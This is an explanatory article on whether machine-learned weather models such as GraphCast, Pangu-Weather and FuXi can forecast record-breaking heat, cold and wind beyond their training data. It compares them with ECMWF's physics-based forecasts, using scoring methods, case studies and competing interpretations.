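# When machine-learned weather models and physical emulators fail outside their training data

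## How learned weather models and physical emulators work

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network that estimates the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. Its builders train it on decades of past weather and mostly do not program the laws of motion into it. Such networks are a type of *emulator* (or surrogate), a trained model that approximates a physical simulation, or the evolution of a physical system, with a small fraction of the computation. Since 2022, learned weather models have matched the best physics-based forecasts on average scores and surpassed them on most of those scores.

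It is less clear how these models perform outside their *training regime*, the range and combinations of conditions represented in the training data. Making predictions for conditions outside that regime is called *extrapolation*. It matters to forecasters because, as Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a warming climate breaks records much more often than a stable one would, so a model fitted only to the past needs to extrapolate.

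### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

Physics-based forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for the motion, mass and energy of the air. Each solution gives the state of the atmosphere a short time later, and the computer repeats the step from there until the forecast covers ten or fifteen days. Many cloud and radiation processes act on scales finer than a cell, so modellers approximate their effect with separate formulas, called parameterisations. The starting state comes from *data assimilation*, which merges a short earlier forecast with new observations into an *analysis*, a best guess of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Jacob Carley of the US National Weather Service said in an interview for WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that a global forecast takes about two and a half hours on as many as tens of thousands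 of processors.

A learned model replaces the solver with a single fitted function. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write it as

x(t + Δt) = NN_θ(x(t))

Here x is the list of all weather values on the global grid, θ is the set of the network's adjustable parameters, and the step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. Training adjusts θ to shrink the difference between the network's output for a past state and the state that actually followed. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own output as the next input. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast applies the same function forty times, and any early error becomes part of the input to every later step.

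Google DeepMind's GraphCast represents each weather state with 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or some 235 million numbers (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). The network takes the two most recent states, six hours apart, and predicts the next. Its developers trained it first on single steps, then on chains of up to twelve, so that the objective also penalised errors that build up over three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised processors, and a ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one of them.

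Unless some physical laws are built into its design, a learned weather model follows the conservation laws for mass, energy and momentum only to the extent that it has learned to from its training examples. The equations of a physics-based model hold at 50 °C just as they do at 30 °C, although its parameterisations and coarse grid introduce errors. A function fitted to data may not hold outside the range of its training examples, and only testing can show how it behaves there.

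The same method works outside meteorology. A model trained on pairs from a fluid simulation instead of the weather record is an emulator of that simulation.

### Training data and reference forecasts

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It provides hourly data from 1940 onward on a grid of roughly 30 km. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) explain in *WeatherBench 2* that ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining observations with forecasts from the 2016 version of its physics-based system, in successive 12-hour windows. The networks therefore learn from data partly shaped by a physical model. In *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, Jacobs reports that Daryl Kleist of the US weather agency NOAA attributes much of the gain in skill of the agency's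 learned models to training on analysis data, which also combine observations with model forecasts.

Developers usually use data from 1979 onward, which gives about forty years. At six-hour intervals that makes some 58,000 states, but neighbouring states are very similar, and the record holds only forty summers. An event that strikes a region once in two hundred years is probably missing from that region's data. A successor, ERA6, is in production, and ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the likely date for the first data.

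Learned weather models are usually compared with ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, has a grid spacing of about 9 km. Its ensemble, ENS, consists of a control run and 50 further runs with slightly altered starting states and physics. Scoring a forecast requires a reference for the true state of the atmosphere. If HRES were scored against ERA5, it would show an error even at step zero, because its starting states differ from ERA5's. Lam and colleagues therefore scored GraphCast against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0, a dataset they assembled from the starting states of successive HRES forecasts. They also started GraphCast only from the 06 and 18 UTC states, because ERA5's states for 00 and 12 UTC draw on observations up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for HRES. Rasp and colleagues cite a difference of up to 5 per cent in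 GraphCast's error from these later observations alone.

### The main models

*Deterministic* models return one predicted value for each place and *lead time*, which is how far ahead the forecast is. GraphCast, one such model, is a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a mesh laid over the globe. Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, in four separate networks with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. It makes a 31-hour forecast by chaining the 24-hour, 6-hour and 1-hour networks, which keeps the number of steps small. FuXi, from Fudan University, uses three networks in turn, for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. NVIDIA's FourCastNet, which has six-hour steps, was among the earliest to work at ERA5's full resolution. Developers usually train deterministic models on squared or absolute error. Squared error in particular pushes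 forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, which weakens predicted extremes.

*Probabilistic* models produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes that represents a probability distribution. GenCast, a diffusion model introduced by Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) in *GenCast*, starts each 12-hour step with random noise and repeatedly refines it into a weather state that could plausibly follow the previous two. Different noise produces a different member of the ensemble. FGN, the design behind Google's WeatherNext 2, needs only one pass per step. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) inject 32 random numbers into the network's internal layers. Because the same numbers act everywhere on the globe, the variation is spatially coherent. They also train four networks separately and pool the forecasts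 to account for uncertainty about the fit. In their tests, FGN runs eight times faster than GenCast and beats it on most measures.

NeuralGCM is a *hybrid* model that solves the large-scale equations of air flow numerically and learns the remaining terms, such as the effects of clouds. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a climate emulator. It takes six-hour steps like a weather model, but it runs for years or decades, with sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels as external inputs. Its users therefore look at statistics, not the weather on a given day.

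Several learned systems are now in routine use. ECMWF's deterministic model, AIFS Single, became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF added a 51-member ensemble, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Both run alongside the IFS. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both to version 2 and ended its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet. NOAA introduced three systems in December 2025: a single forecast (AIGFS), an ensemble (AIGEFS), and a hybrid ensemble that combines 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. According to Jacobs, an AIGFS forecast uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, excluding training. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presents an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

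This turnover matters for interpreting the evidence on extrapolation, because much of it concerns GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which are deterministic models from an earlier generation.

### Three scores

*Root mean square error* (RMSE) measures the typical size of the miss of a single-valued forecast. With forecasts f, observed values o and N cases,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (fₙ − oₙ)² ]

Suppose a model forecasts temperatures of 20, 24 and 31 °C, and the measured temperatures are 21, 23 and 35 °C. The errors are −1, 1 and −4 °C. Their squares average 6, and the square root of that average is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), about 2.45 °C. The RMSE is higher than the average absolute error of 2 °C because squaring gives the large error extra weight. Global scores also weight each grid point by the area it represents, since grid points are closer together near the poles.

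GraphCast became known for its low RMSE. Lam and colleagues compared it with HRES on 69 combinations of variable and altitude at 20 lead times, 1,380 targets in all, using forecasts for 2018, a year outside the training data. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3 per cent of targets, and on 89.9 per cent the difference was statistically significant. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. With the two highest levels excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of the remaining targets. To check whether this advantage came merely from smoother forecasts, Lam and colleagues also blurred both models' forecasts optimally, and GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88.0 per cent of targets. Probabilistic models have since overtaken GraphCast, but later claims followed the pattern it set.

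The *Brier score* applies to forecasts of the probability p that some event will happen, such as a temperature above 35 °C. The outcome o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pₙ − oₙ)²

If a model forecasts an event with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on three days, and the event occurs only on the second, the squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04. Their mean, the Brier score, is about 0.047. A perfect forecast would score 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent every day would score 0.25.

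The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) judges a whole distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or lower, and y is the value that occurs, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the event "z or lower", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. For an ensemble of N members x it becomes

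CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − (1/2N²) Σ Σ |xₙ − xₘ|

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome. The second, which is subtracted, increases with the ensemble's spread. If two members predict 30 and 36 °C and the outcome is 35 °C, the average distance is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the second term is 12/8 = 1.5, and the score is 1.5 °C. A single forecast at their midpoint, 33 °C, would score 2 °C, because the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error. On average, the forecast whose distribution matches the real uncertainty gets the best (lowest) score, so more spread does not always help.

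Some models train directly on the CRPS. FGN does this with two ensemble members at a time, using N(N − 1) in place of N² to correct for the small sample. The first AIFS ENS and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 take a similar approach, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. GenCast trains on a different objective, but Price and colleagues used the CRPS to compare it with ENS and found GenCast significantly better on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets.

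### Why rare events hardly move an average

The headline figures average over the globe and over every day in the test period, as Messori and colleagues stress, so large errors on rare events may barely affect them. Suppose record heat makes up one forecast case in a thousand. Model A has an RMSE of 1 °C on ordinary cases and 5 °C on records, while model B has 1.1 °C on both. Model A's overall RMSE is √(0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 25), or 1.01 °C. That is 8 per cent lower than model B's, although model A's error on records is more than four times as large.

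Probability scores have the same weakness. If an event occurs on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always gives it zero probability earns a Brier score of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. Researchers therefore often report skill relative to a baseline, such as always forecasting the long-run frequency of 1 per cent. That baseline would score 0.0099, slightly better than the forecast of zero.

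Training also optimizes an average. If a rare event contributes a thousandth of the objective, forecasting it correctly improves the objective very little, particularly if doing so reduces accuracy on common days. GraphCast did worse than HRES at the stratospheric levels that had the lowest weight in its training objective. The low weight may explain the result, but this is only a correlation and other explanations are possible. A model with a good global score may forecast extremes well or badly, so judging those forecasts requires scoring extremes separately.

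### Four kinds of unseen condition

"Outside the training data" covers at least four situations, and a model could cope with one and fail at another.

The mildest case is a *local record*, a value more extreme than any in the training years for that place and calendar month. A June temperature of 38 °C may be new for one town and ordinary for another a thousand kilometres south. Messori and colleagues note that an event unprecedented at one location may still have precedents elsewhere in a global model's sample. A network trained on the whole globe might apply what it learned from the southern town to the northern one, but researchers disagree about whether networks do this.

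A model has no comparable examples to learn from when an event is *beyond anything seen anywhere*, such as a tropical cyclone stronger than every cyclone in the training data. Researchers call an event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Few real test cases exist, so researchers usually create their own by removing the strongest events from the data before training.

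In a *new combination of familiar values*, each value lies within its known range, but the values have never occurred together. An example is soil as dry as in late August under a wind pattern typical of May. This kind is the hardest to define because every forecast starts from a new combination if all 235 million numbers in the state are counted. The combination matters only if the few quantities that drive the event have never occurred together, and checking this requires already knowing which quantities those are.

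A *changed law or outside condition* makes the same state evolve differently. The true evolution is x(t + Δt) = Φ(x(t), λ), where x is the state and λ stands for whatever is set from outside, such as the carbon dioxide concentration, the sea temperature in an atmosphere-only model, or the viscosity in a fluid simulation. A network without λ among its inputs cannot detect a change in λ unless the state itself carries a trace of it. Even a network that receives λ has been fitted over only a narrow range of its values. The change in a system's statistics caused by a change in λ is called its *forced response*, and it is the main thing a climate emulator has to get right.

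The kinds overlap. A heatwave in a much warmer climate could break the local record, exceed every value in ERA5 and occur under a changed carbon dioxide concentration, and a poor forecast of it would not be enough to determine which of the three caused the error.

A small shift in the inputs can make forecasts less accurate even when the weather is ordinary. AIFS starts its forecasts from the IFS analysis, and in 2026 ECMWF changed the way it produces that analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that AIFS v1's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20 per cent in tests with the new analysis. The team fine-tuned version 2 on several months of the new analysis, which removed the loss of accuracy almost everywhere. Forecasts of Arctic temperatures remained slightly less accurate, probably because the new data included so little winter.

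## The case that learned models cannot forecast beyond their training data

According to this view, a learned weather model interpolates between past weather patterns, so its forecasts fall short when the weather is more extreme than anything in its training data. Physics-based models do not have this limit, because their equations apply equally to states nobody has observed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues make the strongest case for this view in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026). They tested three learned models on roughly 250,000 record values from a single year.

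### A benchmark made of records

Earlier tests of extremes often used thresholds such as the 95th percentile of the test data. One value in twenty passes that threshold, so forty years of training data contain plenty of examples. Zhang and colleagues wanted events with no local precedent. For each grid cell s and calendar month m, they took the highest value x in ERA5 over the training years:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m from 1979 to 2017

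Here x is either the temperature 2 m above the ground or the wind speed at 10 m. Any value above r in the test year counts as a heat or wind record, and any temperature below the corresponding minimum counts as a cold record. The threshold stays fixed even where values in 2018 or 2019 exceeded it, because most of the models were not trained on those years.

The test years were 2018 and 2020, the only ones for which the WeatherBench 2 archive held GraphCast forecasts. FuXi forecasts existed only for 2020. In that year, the 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica produced 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Zhang and colleagues scored each cell at 00 and 12 UTC, so about one case in 1,100 was a heat record. The heat records include those from the Siberian heatwave of early 2020 and the August heatwave in the United States.

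Whether a local record counts as extrapolation depends on the definition. One common definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses every training point. With enough variables, almost every new weather state lies outside the hull, and computing it is impractical anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a stricter criterion, that at least one variable must lie outside its own past range. They apply it to the value at the time being forecast. The starting state may be ordinary, so forecasting a record always requires a new output from the network but not necessarily a new input.

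### The ranking reverses

Over all cases in 2020, the results agreed with earlier benchmarks. GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, though Pangu-Weather did not, and all three had lower wind errors at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest error at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrowed after day five. This matters because many warnings depend on forecasts one or two days ahead, which should also be the easiest to get right.

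The learned models' forecasts were consistently too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The bias (the average of forecast minus observation) grew almost linearly with the margin by which the new value beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues presented slides in May 2026 that plot this bias for two-day forecasts and margins of up to 6 °C or 6 m/s. The bias scales extend to about 5 °C too cool for heat, 10 °C too warm for cold and 12 m/s too weak for wind.

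HRES was much less sensitive to the margin. Its error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it mildly underestimated heat and wind records as the margin grew. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat too in an earlier preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, so the published claim for the physics-based model is slightly weaker.

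The learned models also forecast too few records. HRES forecast about as many as its own reference data contained, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. A correct total can still fall on the wrong days, so Zhang and colleagues also measured two proportions:

Precision = correctly forecast records / all forecast records

Recall = correctly forecast records / all observed records

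If 1,000 records occur and a model forecasts 600, of which 450 are correct, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall 45 per cent. A more cautious model would have higher precision but lower recall. To compare models fairly, Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up and down by up to 1.5 times their standard deviation and tracked how precision and recall changed together. If GraphCast were only too cautious, a large enough upward shift would bring it level with HRES. But it stayed behind at every lead time and for all three types of record, as did Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Lam and colleagues had found GraphCast ahead of HRES in a similar test on milder extremes, so the weakness seems to begin somewhere between moderate extremes and records.

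### From bias to a soft cap

Zhang and colleagues infer from these results that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A record lies beyond every training value for its place and month.
2. The learned models do worse than HRES on records, although they mostly do better on weather in general.
3. Their errors on records lean towards past values and grow with the margin.
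4. All three models show this pattern, across regions and seasons.
5. HRES shows much less of it for the same events.
6. Therefore the learned models behave as if they had an implicit soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data.

If an observation exceeds the old record r by a margin d, the forecast under a soft cap can be written as r + a × d, which has a bias of −(1 − a) × d. The cap is hard when a = 0, so that no forecast passes the old record, and disappears when a = 1. For an old record of 35 °C and new values of 36, 38 and 41 °C, a hard cap would give errors of −1, −3 and −6 °C, and a soft cap with a = 0.5 would give −0.5, −1.5 and −3 °C. In both cases the bias grows in a straight line with the margin, as Zhang and colleagues found. The learned models do forecast some records, however, which rules out a hard cap.

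The argument depends mostly on its third step. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues show that small neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly and still behave arbitrarily outside it. Arbitrary errors would go in both directions, but the weather models err in one direction and by a predictable amount. The soft cap is therefore a more specific claim than that neural networks extrapolate badly. However, a forecast of the average outcome also falls short of whichever outcomes turn out extreme, whether or not the training data contains precedents. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) bases its objection on this.

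The bias below the old record could help to separate the two explanations. If the training maximum acts as a cap, the bias should be small just below the record and start to grow around it. If the forecasts are simply too close to the average, the bias should already be growing well below the record, with no change in slope at the record itself. Zhang and colleagues plot the bias only from the record upwards, so their plot is consistent with both explanations. The contrast with GraphCast's good results on moderate extremes favours a cap, but only indirectly.

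The fourth step excludes some explanations. Heat records have different physical causes in Siberia and in the tropics, so an error in one process is unlikely to explain a bias that appears in both. A particular architecture cannot be responsible either, because GraphCast is a graph network and the other two are transformers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. But the models also share a type of training objective, the error of a single forecast value, so their agreement cannot show whether the data or the objective causes the errors.

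The comparison with HRES is similarly ambiguous. Sebastian Engelke, who co-wrote the study, argues in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that physical laws keep forecasts reliable when the atmosphere enters a new state. That is plausible, but HRES also has a finer grid than the learned models and computes one possible course of the weather instead of an average. Any of these differences could help it forecast high values.

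Even the first step needs a qualification, because a local record may have precedents elsewhere in the global training data. The GraphCast version that produced the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data up to 2019. If a cell had a more extreme value in 2018 or 2019, its 2020 "record" could lie within GraphCast's training range. The 2018 test does not have this problem, because that version was trained only on data up to 2017, and the results were the same.

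### What the authors' checks exclude

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. Because these references differ, they ran a second comparison with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using HRES-fc0 to score every model and to determine which events counted as records. HRES again had the lowest errors, so its lead does not depend on using separate references.

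The result may still depend on which reference dataset the models share. HRES-fc0 and ERA5 describe the same weather, and their counts of heat records for 2020 were close, with 170,136 in HRES-fc0. But HRES-fc0 contained 109,155 cold records and 338,235 wind records, about three and six times the ERA5 counts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the finer grid of HRES-fc0 may account for the difference. If so, many of the additional records come from comparing fine-grid values with coarse-grid maxima.

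*Beyond the record* (2026), an October preprint, adds the missing comparison by scoring all models against ERA5. At a lead time of 48 hours, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had lower errors than HRES on heat and cold records. On wind records, HRES had the lower error under every combination of references. Its advantage was less consistent when models were scored on whether they forecast that a record would occur, or only on records that both models had forecast. The evidence that learned models fall short on wind strength is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so on heat and cold, where which model has the lower error depends on the reference.

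The developers of GraphCast's operational version had fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which included the record-breaking events of 2020 used in the operational test. It still did worse than HRES on those events, so a lack of precedents cannot fully explain the result. This counts somewhat against the soft-cap reading, although a short period of fine-tuning may not be enough to change what the model learned from four decades of data.

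Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred rewards exaggeration, a problem known as the *forecaster's dilemma*. Someone who adds 3 °C to every forecast will do well on record-hot days, and the false alarms on other days won't be counted. As a further check, Zhang and colleagues therefore selected cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the lower error. They also point out that the models' errors over all weather are of similar size, which would not be so if one of them routinely exaggerated. Exaggeration is therefore unlikely to explain HRES's lead, though the set of jointly forecast records is much smaller than the original one and covers only one learned model.

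Zhang and colleagues varied the definition of a record as well, and HRES stayed ahead each time:

- The 2018 test, without FuXi, gave the same pattern as 2020. The Pacific was moving from La Niña to El Niño in 2018 and the other way in 2020, which matters because this cycle strongly affects where temperature records fall.
- Replacing calendar months with a 31-day window around each date left 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records in 2020. About 70 per cent of them were also monthly records.
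- Keeping only the largest exceedance per month in each cell prevented long heatwaves from counting many times over.
- Scoring at 06 and 18 UTC added records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia. The original times mostly miss the afternoon there, while the record to beat includes afternoon values.

The design favours the learned models in one respect, because their ERA5 starting states for 00 and 12 UTC use later observations than the HRES starting states do.

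The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because heat over Siberia covers thousands of neighbouring cells and each counts as a separate record. Records also cluster in particular places. In a similar count, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found grid points where temperatures exceeded the monthly record more than 70 times during the evaluation period. The narrow confidence bands that Zhang and colleagues report therefore probably overstate the certainty. They did not test rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases, and they did not check the forecasts against weather stations.

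### A heatwave, a windstorm and sudden turns

Studies of individual disasters show in more detail how the forecasts go wrong, though each is a sample of one. The Pacific Northwest heatwave of late June 2021 killed more than 1,400 people and reached 49.6 °C, breaking Canada's all-time record by 4.6 °C. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compares forecast errors at the heatwave's peak with errors in the same region in the ordinary summer of 2022. At lead times beyond a week, the errors of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet reached at least three times their 2022 size, while those of HRES were up to twice as large. HRES had the smallest error during the heatwave at lead times of up to six and a half days, whereas the learned models were more accurate in summer 2022.

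That matches the pattern in the record benchmark, and Pasche and colleagues suggest extrapolation as a possible cause. But in the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had errors similar to those of HRES, and they better forecast the drop in temperature after the peak. They were also considerably more accurate than HRES for the winter storm that cut off power in Texas in February 2021. Pasche and colleagues warn that their comparison covers only a few days.

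Storm Ciarán, which killed at least 16 people in Europe in November 2023, gives a clearer view of the mechanism. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, examined forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet. All four placed the storm well and predicted a central pressure of 951 to 955 hPa, close to the 954 hPa in the analysis. Their peak winds, however, were far too weak:

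| Source | Peak wind, 2 November 2023, 00 UTC |
|---|---|
| Four learned models, two days ahead | 25–26 m/s |
| ERA5 | 30 m/s |
| IFS analysis | 34 m/s |
| HRES, two days ahead | 36 m/s |

The coarser grid of ERA5 explains part of the gap between the learned models and the IFS analysis, but the models' winds were also 4 to 5 m/s weaker than those in ERA5 itself. Physics-based forecasts made with the ERA5 system did not have this bias, so Charlton-Perez and colleagues conclude that training on ERA5 is unlikely to be the cause. The learned models did not reproduce the sharp temperature contrast along one of the storm's fronts or the narrow band of strong wind southwest of its centre. Windstorm losses rise very steeply with wind speed (a common rule uses the cube of the gust speed relative to a damage threshold), so a moderate error in wind can mean a large error in expected damage.

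However, Ciarán is weak evidence that learned models cannot forecast beyond their training data. The storm set a record for the lowest November pressure observed in England, and the models forecast pressure well. Their error was in the winds, where they smoothed out a narrow feature, and this kind of smoothing can also occur in storms that break no records.

With typhoon tracks, the difficulty lies in an unusual course of events and not in an extreme value. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, sorted 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024 by the shape of their path. They compared the position errors of Pangu-Weather with those of the IFS, with both starting from ECMWF's analysis:

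| Type of path | Typhoons | Pangu-Weather's average error relative to the IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Typhoon Khanun, which made two sharp turns within five days in 2023, was even harder to forecast. Pangu-Weather matched the physics-based models for the first two days, but its average error over one to five days was 18.8 per cent larger than that of the IFS. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the scarcity of such typhoons in the training data, but looping paths were rarer than sudden turns in their sample, and Pangu-Weather had its largest advantage on those. Their explanation based on the surrounding winds fits better. When these winds are weak, a typhoon's path depends more on its inner structure, which Pangu-Weather reproduces poorly. Loops tended to occur under stronger surrounding winds,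 which it forecasts well. The two unusual groups contained only 14 and 7 typhoons, so the percentages are uncertain.

### How typical these failures are

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that directly compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes. For extremes that have precedents in the training data, learned models are mostly better at temperature and at the tracks of tropical cyclones. Results for heavy rain are mixed, and physics-based models tend to be better at intensity. Only a handful of the papers cover record-breaking events, and physics-based models mostly do better in these. Messori and colleagues consider the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues the most comprehensive test available, so the overall conclusion about records depends heavily on one study.

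Learned models forecast some record-breaking events well, at least in part. A cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 brought record temperature drops, including one of more than 34 °C in twelve hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. GraphCast forecast the location and timing of the record rainfall in the Chinese province of Henan in July 2021 better than HRES but underestimated the total. For the exceptional heat in northern China in June 2023, a learned ensemble called GenEPS gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble, although the averages of both were too low in the northeast. GraphCast also forecast, days in advance, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

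In several of these cases, the learned models got the place and time right but the strength wrong. That limits the claim that they fail on everything new, since unprecedented events usually grow out of familiar large-scale patterns. The errors in strength are also a problem for the soft cap, because Messori and colleagues describe the same weakness in storms well within the historical range. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models matched a physics-based model's track but underestimated the winds. If learned models underestimate the strength of familiar storms, some of their underestimation of records must have the same cause and not come from extrapolation.

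The practical advice for forecasting centres is the same whatever the cause. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, another of the study's authors, called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a co-author of the review, agreed in the same article that caution is needed, but noted that the three learned models belong to an "older generation". Zhang and Engelke expect the newer probabilistic models to have similar limits because those models learn from the same historical data. The two are now testing them, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026).

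## The case that the comparison, not the model, produces the failure

A deterministic learned model and HRES each give a single temperature for noon tomorrow in Paris, but the learned model estimates the average of the temperatures that could occur, while HRES computes the temperature in one possible course of the weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, an October 2026 preprint, that scoring both as the same kind of forecast makes learned models look worse on extremes than they are. When they compared probability forecasts from learned and physical models, two learned models predicted record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble did.

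### What a squared-error forecast aims at

Suppose a cold front will reach a town either before or after noon, with equal odds, and the noon temperature will be 20 °C or 30 °C accordingly. A forecast of 30 °C has a squared error of either 0 or 100, which averages 50. A forecast of 25 °C has a squared error of 25 in both cases, so it scores better, although the temperature will certainly not be 25 °C. In general, for a forecast f of an uncertain outcome Y,

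E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²

The choice of f doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals the mean of Y. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards the *conditional mean*, the average of all outcomes that could follow from the present state. (Some developers use absolute error instead, which leads to the median, and this equals the mean when the distribution is symmetric.) The conditional mean gets closer to ordinary conditions as the weather becomes less predictable.

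HRES does not average this way, so it may predict an extreme correctly, miss it or overshoot it. Wessel and colleagues conclude that muted extremes in a deterministic learned model follow from its training target and are not in themselves a defect. Zhang and colleagues accept that such models tend to smooth out features like sharp wind peaks, but still attribute the errors on record-breaking events at least partly to a failure of extrapolation.

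### A perfect forecast whose bias grows

An invented example shows how much averaging alone can affect a forecast. Suppose the temperature is 30 °C plus two independent, normally distributed parts, each with a mean of zero. The forecaster knows the first part, P, which has a standard deviation of 3 °C. Nobody can predict the second part, U, which has a standard deviation of 2 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then 30 °C + P, which uses all the available information and has no upper limit.

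On days that turn out very hot, both parts are usually high, and the forecast contains only one of them. P accounts for 9/13 of the total variance, so on days when the thermometer shows y, the average forecast is

30 + (9/13) × (y − 30)

| Observed | Average forecast | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 33.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 40 °C | 36.9 °C | 3.1 °C |
| 42 °C | 38.3 °C | 3.7 °C |

The shortfall grows by 4/13 of a degree, or about 0.31 °C, with every further degree. The real temperature exceeds 40 °C on 2.8 days in a thousand, about six times as often as the forecast, which does so on 0.43.

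Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models were biased in one direction, that this bias grew linearly with the margin, and that the models forecast too few records. A forecaster with no cap produces the same symptoms, so they do not prove that a cap exists.

The slope of the line could still be informative. If the unpredictable part had a standard deviation of 1 °C, as it might a day or two ahead, the shortfall would grow by only 0.1 °C per degree. If a learned model's bias grew much faster than its ordinary errors imply, something else, possibly a soft cap, would have to explain the difference. Testing this requires knowing the model's ordinary error at the same places and lead times as the records.

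### Whether the difference in target explains HRES's lead

The same example can test Wessel and colleagues' argument. They do not make the following calculation, which is an inference from the example.

Suppose a perfect simulation, an idealised version of "one possible evolution", is given P and draws its own unpredictable part at random from the correct distribution. On days that reach 40 °C, its predictable part averages 6.9 °C, as before. Its unpredictable part averages zero, because it is drawn independently of the real one. The average forecast is therefore 36.9 °C again, the same as for the conditional mean, but the random draw adds scatter.

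| Forecast | Average when 40 °C occurs | RMSE on those days | RMSE on all days | Forecasts above 40 °C, relative to the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 36.9 °C | 3.5 °C | 2.0 °C | 0.15 |
| Random draw | 36.9 °C | 4.0 °C | 2.8 °C | 1 |
| Conditional mean, departures from 30 °C enlarged by 20% | 38.3 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.1 °C | about 1 |
| Conditional mean plus 3 °C | 39.9 °C | 1.7 °C | 3.6 °C | 3.5 |

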